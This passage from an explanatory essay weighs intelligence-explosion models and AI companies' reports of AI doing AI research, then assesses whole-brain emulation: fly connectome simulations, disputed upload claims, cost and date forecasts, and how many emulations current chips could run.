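and with t measured in rounds it reaches infinity after a single round, or six months. Both versions are faster than exponential, but only the continuous one has a date by which ability passes every limit. For the step-by-step version to have such a date, the rounds must keep getting shorter and approach zero length quickly. If the shortest possible round takes a week, or even a second, growth can be enormous but never infinite in a finite time.

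Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. He describes a plausible course in which growth speeds up as automation shortens the rounds toward that minimum. Growth then continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. Most of the acceleration would come from the switch from human to machine speed, which can happen only once.

This matters for the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues. At ten times today's pace of progress, software has to double in efficiency every two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or longer. Developers could improve an existing model without retraining it, or shorten the runs with more efficient methods, but Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. He adds that a period of accelerating growth isn't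 enough to tell whether an explosion will follow.

### More kinds of work, and more work per chip

A model that measures research effort as a single number implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides AI research into tasks. AI becomes more capable when it can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient when it gets more done per chip on the tasks it can already do. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

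If only efficiency improves, the work that people still have to do limits research output. In Tadepalli's model, automating half the tasks could raise output to at most about six times what the human staff would produce alone, even with unlimited AI labour, and automating 90% could raise it to about 370 times. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same number of AI workers over more tasks. They take over work from people, but their total output hardly grows.

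Tadepalli calculates a version of r for efficiency and another for capability, and both must be above 1. AI software is becoming about 2.5 times as efficient every year, while the number of research staff is growing about 2.4 times. Dividing the yearly doublings in efficiency by the yearly doublings in staff gives an r of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, and estimates that each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that comes from bigger computers, r is 3.45. The 95% ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

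Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different input values. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the other 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result is right, a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold.

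The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. None of those in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did, and existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The result for capability looks more reliable, but it assumes that the time a task takes a person determines whether AI can do it, and that METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, have the same mix of lengths as tasks in AI research. Choosing a promising research question may take an experienced scientist ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming.

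Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also separate capability from efficiency, but try to measure the feedback more directly. They look for the point at which AI can keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues report that Cunningham's team found that productivity gains have not reached that point, though the newest systems are probably getting close. An explosion requires reaching it, but a company could pass it and still see only a mild acceleration.

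### What the AI companies report

Nearly all the figures on AI's current share of AI research come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of research and development that its Claude models complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. To estimate the second share, Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals, as Tadepalli notes, so outsiders can't check the ratings or use them in a model.

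The share of research work that AI does also differs from how much it speeds research up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people spread the time they saved over the other 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. On Tadepalli's more generous assumptions about how well one task can substitute for another, it could go at most about 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, as one would expect from this arithmetic. By the first calculation, AI would have to do 90% of the work to make research ten times as fast.

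OpenAI says almost every part of the company uses AI, but Chan and colleagues report that its GPT-6 model still fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, they are evidence against full automation arriving very soon, and most of the calculations above start from full automation. They are weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, since a model might speed up most of a project while still failing at its hardest steps.

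Some evidence comes from outside the companies' own accounts of their work. An automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. That saves less than a day on a three-month training run. If the recent trend in METR's time horizons continues, AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, according to Chan and colleagues, but they note that success on benchmarks often fails to carry over to real work.

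Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen at a nearly steady rate since 2024, while AI's part in AI research has grown from very little to a good deal. AI may so far have added little to the pace of research, or it may have sped it up just enough to make up for discoveries getting harder. To tell which, economists would need to know how much AI companies spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI to do research. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require the companies to report these figures.

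## How close brain emulation is, and whether it could still come first

AI already does part of the research that improves AI, but nobody has yet emulated a whole animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* is the usual example of disappointing progress. Biologists have mapped the connectomes of nine more worms since the first in 1986, yet no program behaves as a particular worm would. The most advanced simulation, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic crawling, but its connection strengths never change, so it can't learn.

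The worm is hard to emulate even though it has only 302 neurons. To model a neuron accurately, researchers need to record the real one's activity, and a crawling worm twists into shapes that no tracking software can follow. The best recordings capture about half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that can move, according to Asimov Press. The worm shows that even a complete wiring map can be of little use on its own. Some larger animals are easier to record, so they could be emulated before the worm.

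### A simulated fly brain

The fruit fly has given better results. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons from an adult fly's brain, all following the same simple rule. A neuron at rest has a voltage of −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and it then drifts back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to −52. Between firings,

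dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

where v is the voltage, V_rest is −52 millivolts, g is the recent input from other neurons, and T is 20 milliseconds. A steady input therefore has to exceed 7 millivolts to make the neuron fire. The connectome supplied the number of synapses, and earlier experiments supplied the voltages and times. The researchers could adjust only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

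The researchers switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar and watched MN9, a neuron that lifts part of the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the model's success depended on the fly's actual wiring.

News coverage credited the model with 95% accuracy in predicting a fly's movements, as in Torre News' *Scientists complete first-ever ‘virtual brain upload’*. That figure probably comes from a single experiment on 106 types of neuron. For each type, the researchers predicted whether activating it would make MN9 fire, then used light to activate the same type in living flies and watched the feeding tube.

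| | Flies lifted the tube | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of 106 types, or 95%. But most types have no effect on the tube, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model's more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with only one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions the team tested, 91% were right. Excluding this experiment, 84% were.

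That is a strong result for a model with one adjustable number. However, the tests concerned feeding and grooming, and they don't measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces. Some of the model's mistakes have a clear cause. Its neurons stay silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. In a living brain, many neurons are always active, and one neuron can trigger an action by silencing another that was preventing that action. The model missed a type of neuron called Phantom that probably works this way.

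### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking around a sandpit, grooming itself and eating banana, with a display of flickering neurons alongside. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the fly "a copy of a biological brain", and its chief executive said the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years.

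Eon had connected the brain model of Shiu and colleagues to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical blog post, explains how the two work together. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands out of the brain and translates their activity into an instruction such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers already built into the body model for walking and grooming carry out the instruction.

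In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. The walking would therefore look right whatever the brain model did, as long as some signal switched on the right controller. The blog post argues that a short script would produce much the same video by making the fly groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

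Eon Systems was more careful in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress". Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the simulation was not a full copy of a fly. Even supporters of emulation objected to the publicity, and Carboncopies called for agreed tests of success in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*.

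Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the same criticism with an experiment. Her team linked the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked, even though worms have no legs. The team's paper, *The digital sphinx*, therefore shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence that the brain model behind it is accurate.

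Peer reviewers agreed that Eon's claim was unjustified, but they also found the rebuttal too loose. Brunton's team had not tried a random network or a shuffled worm connectome. Crawling is also rhythmic, so the worm's wiring might contain a rhythm that helps with walking. The experiment also didn't copy Eon's method, because Eon chose at least some of the links between brain and body by hand. A fairer test would shuffle the fly's connectome inside Eon's program and check whether the virtual fly still found its food. Shiu and colleagues ran that kind of test for feeding in 2024. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus in Virginia, said that Eon had not published enough detail to tell whether its virtual fly does better than a random network.

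### What a connectome leaves out

In September 2026 an international consortium published the connectome of a male fly, including the nerve cord that Eon had left out. The map contains 166,700 neurons, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* from MRC LMB, a British laboratory that co-led the work. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count 125 million connections and call the map the largest of any brain so far by number of neurons. With it, researchers can try to make a simulated brain move the legs through a simulated nerve cord instead of using a trained controller.

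Even a perfect wiring map leaves out much of what a brain does. Modellers still have to predict which connections excite and which inhibit. Fly connectomes also omit electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford found that fly neurons with partly similar connections did not necessarily respond to the same sights. In the worm, the wiring is a poor predictor of how activity spreads, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

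Researchers can fill some of these gaps if they know what a circuit is for. Turaga's team built 50 models of the fly's visual system from its connectome and trained each one to perform a visual task. The models' activity agreed almost entirely with recordings from 26 earlier studies. This method would be much harder to apply to the parts of a human brain that hold a person's memories or sense of right and wrong, because no one knows what those parts' correct output should be.

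Learning is a bigger problem, because a connectome records a single moment. Neurons respond to signals within milliseconds, and biologists have good equations for this. Some connections grow stronger or weaker for a few seconds, and others for hours or longer. Over days and weeks, new connections form and old ones disappear. Slower processes involve more chemistry, and biologists know less about them. An emulation that included only the fast processes might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could not form a lasting memory.

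The slow changes are hard to measure because microscopes that show all of a synapse's fine detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't examine the same synapse twice that way. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and stop each batch at a different time. At $30 to $100 per measurement, a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. The neurons also need one to three months to mature, which more money wouldn't shorten.

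Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined the connectome of one small circuit with other data to produce a detailed model of how the circuit learns. The study covers only part of the fish's hindbrain, but it shows that a static map of a circuit can help explain learning.

### Cost and dates for a mouse and a human

The physician Maximilian Schons led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a 175-page survey, and summarised it for Asimov Press. When he first looked into emulation in 2023, he thought the idea was absurd. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, had just estimated that mapping a mouse connectome might take 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion.

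Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough, because of three advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which lets them use light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. They can give each neuron its own combination of coloured labels, so software can tell neighbouring neurons apart. And Google's tracing program, PATHFINDER, cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. Human connectomes would be infeasible without that kind of automation, since the male fly connectome took 44 person-years of labour, and at the same rate per neuron a human brain would take about 23 million.

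Recording living brains lags far behind mapping dead ones. Light-based methods can record about a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that a whole human brain would require 17.2 trillion readings a second, nearly a million times as many. For large brains, he expects researchers to infer neurons' activity from their structure and chemistry instead, though he calls this speculative.

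| Brain | Neurons | Schons's date | His cost | How far off he might be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or fish larva | Under 1 million | In 3 to 8 years | About $100 million | – |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 times the cost, 10 more years |
| Human | 86 billion | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

Schons acknowledges that his date for human brain emulation is optimistic, and it depends on emulating a small brain first. It is earlier than the 2064 median in Sandberg's 2014 simulation, although Schons's margin of error extends to the end of the century. His budget of tens of billions of dollars for the whole emulation also requires costs to keep falling, since he estimates that a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices.

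Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, because nobody can get complete data from one. They would behave like a human in general, without any particular person's memories or personality. But the safety case depends on choosing a trustworthy person to scan. A project that can only produce an average of many people can't make that choice, and would have to discover the emulation's character after building it.

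### How soon emulation could follow advanced AI

Schons doubts that AI will speed this up much, since the work involves dozens of sequential steps, many of which depend on chemistry. In 2026 a critic of emulation research tried to estimate the delay by imagining that AI able to do any human's thinking arrived tomorrow and handled all the design, tracing and checking. Laboratories would still have to do the physical work.

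A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. With the swelling method, one microscope has imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, a whole brain would take roughly 900,000 years of microscope time. Faster microscopes collect data 56 times as quickly, which would reduce this to 16,000 years. With 16,000 of these microscopes, costing perhaps $4 billion at present prices, and one to two thousand laboratory workers, a project could finish in a year. Finishing in three months would take about four times as many microscopes and workers. More equipment would not shorten the weeks that the tissue needs to set in gel, swell and take up the stains.

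Scanning a human brain destroys it, so if technicians failed to stain an important protein, they could not scan the same brain again. The project would therefore first have to work out the rules by which neurons learn, then scan and emulate at least one mouse to test the method. If everything worked on the first attempt and the project had about $10 billion for equipment, the work might take six months in total, but a year or longer is more likely.

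The scanning estimate depends on a microscope that does not exist. Fast microscopes can't yet see enough detail to trace every connection, and nobody has combined them with the method that can. An advanced AI might also find a quicker way to scan a brain. The critic doubts it, since any method must extract an enormous amount of information from tissue that blocks light, but this doubt relies on predicting the limits of a much cleverer designer. On the other hand, the six-month estimate allows for no serious setbacks, although researchers have struggled for forty years to emulate a worm's brain.

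Even a short delay could make emulations too late to help. In Davidson's model, AI far surpassed human ability 1 to 12 months after reaching human level. If both estimates are right, the first emulation would start thinking around the time the takeoff ended.

### How many emulations the world's chips could run

The same critic estimated how many emulations existing hardware could support, starting from the more detailed of two brain models in the 2025 report. That model uses about 80,000 operations a second for each of the human brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses, or about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second in total. An H100, a high-end Nvidia AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second of the kind brain simulation needs, so one emulation would need about 200,000 chips.

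That number can come down, because the model updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although a typical neuron fires only about once a second. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it would do far less arithmetic, and memory would become the main limit. With the extra data needed for learning, the synapses would take up about 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need about 40,000 chips. Leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce this to 20,000, the critic's central estimate, or even 10,000.

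The forecast behind *AI 2027* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so

40,000,000 / 20,000 = 2,000 emulations

if people used the chips for nothing else.

| Chips per emulation | All AI chips, end of 2026 | 1% of them | All AI chips, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 emulations | 40 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 emulations | 20 | 5,000 |
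| 40,000 | 1,000 emulations | 10 | 2,500 |

They would not be very fast, either. The simulation moves forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish a step before any can begin the next. With 20,000 chips, each would need about 11 microseconds per step to compute its share of the neurons. At five times human speed, it would have 20 microseconds per step, leaving some time to exchange signals with the others. At ten times human speed, it would have only 10, which is less than the computation alone requires, so this hardware could not come close to Hanson's thousandfold speeds.

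The estimate of 2,000 is weakest on communication between chips. It relies on tests with single chips, and nobody knows how much time 20,000 chips would lose waiting for each other's signals. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,000 processors, mostly guessing at the wiring and giving each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the real number of synapses. Their simulation ran at 1/120 of real time, mainly because of communication delays. An emulation at five times human speed would have to run 600 times faster than that while simulating a more complicated brain.

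The assumption that weak synapses can be left out is another guess, because no one has tested whether a detailed brain simulation still works without them. If they have to be included, the number of emulations falls to 1,000. The critic also worked out many of the hardware figures with an AI model's help and calls them rough.

The largest uncertainty is how much detail an emulation needs. If it had to track individual molecules, all the world's chips might not be enough to run one. But by one well-known estimate, matching the brain's abilities without copying its biology takes about 10^15 operations a second, thousands of times less than the detailed model needs. If engineers could compress an emulation to fit on 100 chips, the 2026 stock of chips could run 400,000 of them. Once they had a working emulation, they might compress it by training an ordinary neural network to imitate it. The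 network could reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but the critic doubts it would capture how a person's beliefs and memories change over years.

### Whether the first emulations would cause a sudden change

An emulation that used 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. At five times human speed, each hour of thought would cost $8,000, against perhaps $200 for a highly paid human expert. Nobody would make a second copy to save on wages, so there would be no start to the rush of investment that Hanson predicted. Running emulations on every AI chip in the world would provide the equivalent of about 10,000 workers. By contrast, Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers once it had a model good enough to do the job.

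These figures are for an emulation built in 2026, but Schons doesn't expect one until the late 2040s. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, computing will be about 2,000 times cheaper by 2048, and the hour that costs $40,000 in 2026 will cost about $20. An emulation that arrived then would be cheaper than most professionals from the start. This hardware overhang could produce the sharp transition Hanson described, provided AI had not already taken the jobs.

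That condition is unlikely to hold. Cheaper chips help AI at least as much, and AI developers can redesign their systems to suit the chips, whereas an emulation has to reproduce the brain as it evolved. AI also has far more money and people. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and their funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. The critic expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, before even Schons's optimistic date for emulation.

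If advanced AI did the research, people could go from emulating a fly to emulating a human in a year or two, much faster than any forecast based on human scientists. But emulation might still change little, because AI could already do an emulation's work for less. Emulation could start a takeoff only if AI stalled for decades or governments restricted it.

### The case for emulation during a pause in AI

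Emulations could still matter for safety mainly if there is a long pause in AI development, and much depends on when that pause starts. If governments stopped AI before it could do neuroscience, people would have to build the emulations themselves, which would take more than twenty years on Schons's schedule. If they stopped it just afterwards, AI could help, and emulation might take about a year. If a pause had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting one year but only a 12% chance of lasting twenty. The later pause is more promising for emulation, but it requires governments to use human-level AI for brain research while preventing anyone from improving it.

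The critic considered whether spending $100 million on emulation now would help in that later kind of pause, and concluded that it would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, because AI would redo most of the earlier work. Those days matter only if the pause would otherwise have collapsed during them. If emulation takes 12 months, the chance of this is at most

0.3 / (e × 12) ≈ 0.9%

where e is about 2.718. The critic used 0.3% as a more typical value. Multiplying by a 1% chance that such a pause happens and emulations are useful in it, and by a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time, gives a reduction of about three in a million.

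These inputs are all guesses. Someone who put the chance of a useful pause at 20% would calculate a benefit twenty times as large. The calculation also leaves out the earlier kind of pause, in which human scientists do all the work and AI never makes their results obsolete. Research done now would be worth much more in that case, but the pause would have to last much longer.

A similar estimate suggests that emulation research does little to speed up AI. If neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, and $100 million is 7% of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience, that money brings advanced AI forward by less than a day for each year until it arrives. Neuromorphic AI is then a small worry on average, though a rare discovery could have a large effect. Byrnes expects such a discovery, a simple method behind the cortex. Including a 20% chance per decade of a finding that saves five years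 raises neuroscience's share of AI progress from 3% to 10%, and the speedup to two or three days per year. Someone who shares Byrnes's view would put the chance much higher.

Schons began with AI safety in mind. He hoped developers could transfer thought and behaviour from human brains directly into AI models, which might then share human values. He is now less sure of this because AI is moving so fast, and gives more weight to using emulations as scientific instruments, for example to try out ideas about mental illness before testing them on living brains. That use would remain valuable even if AI came first.
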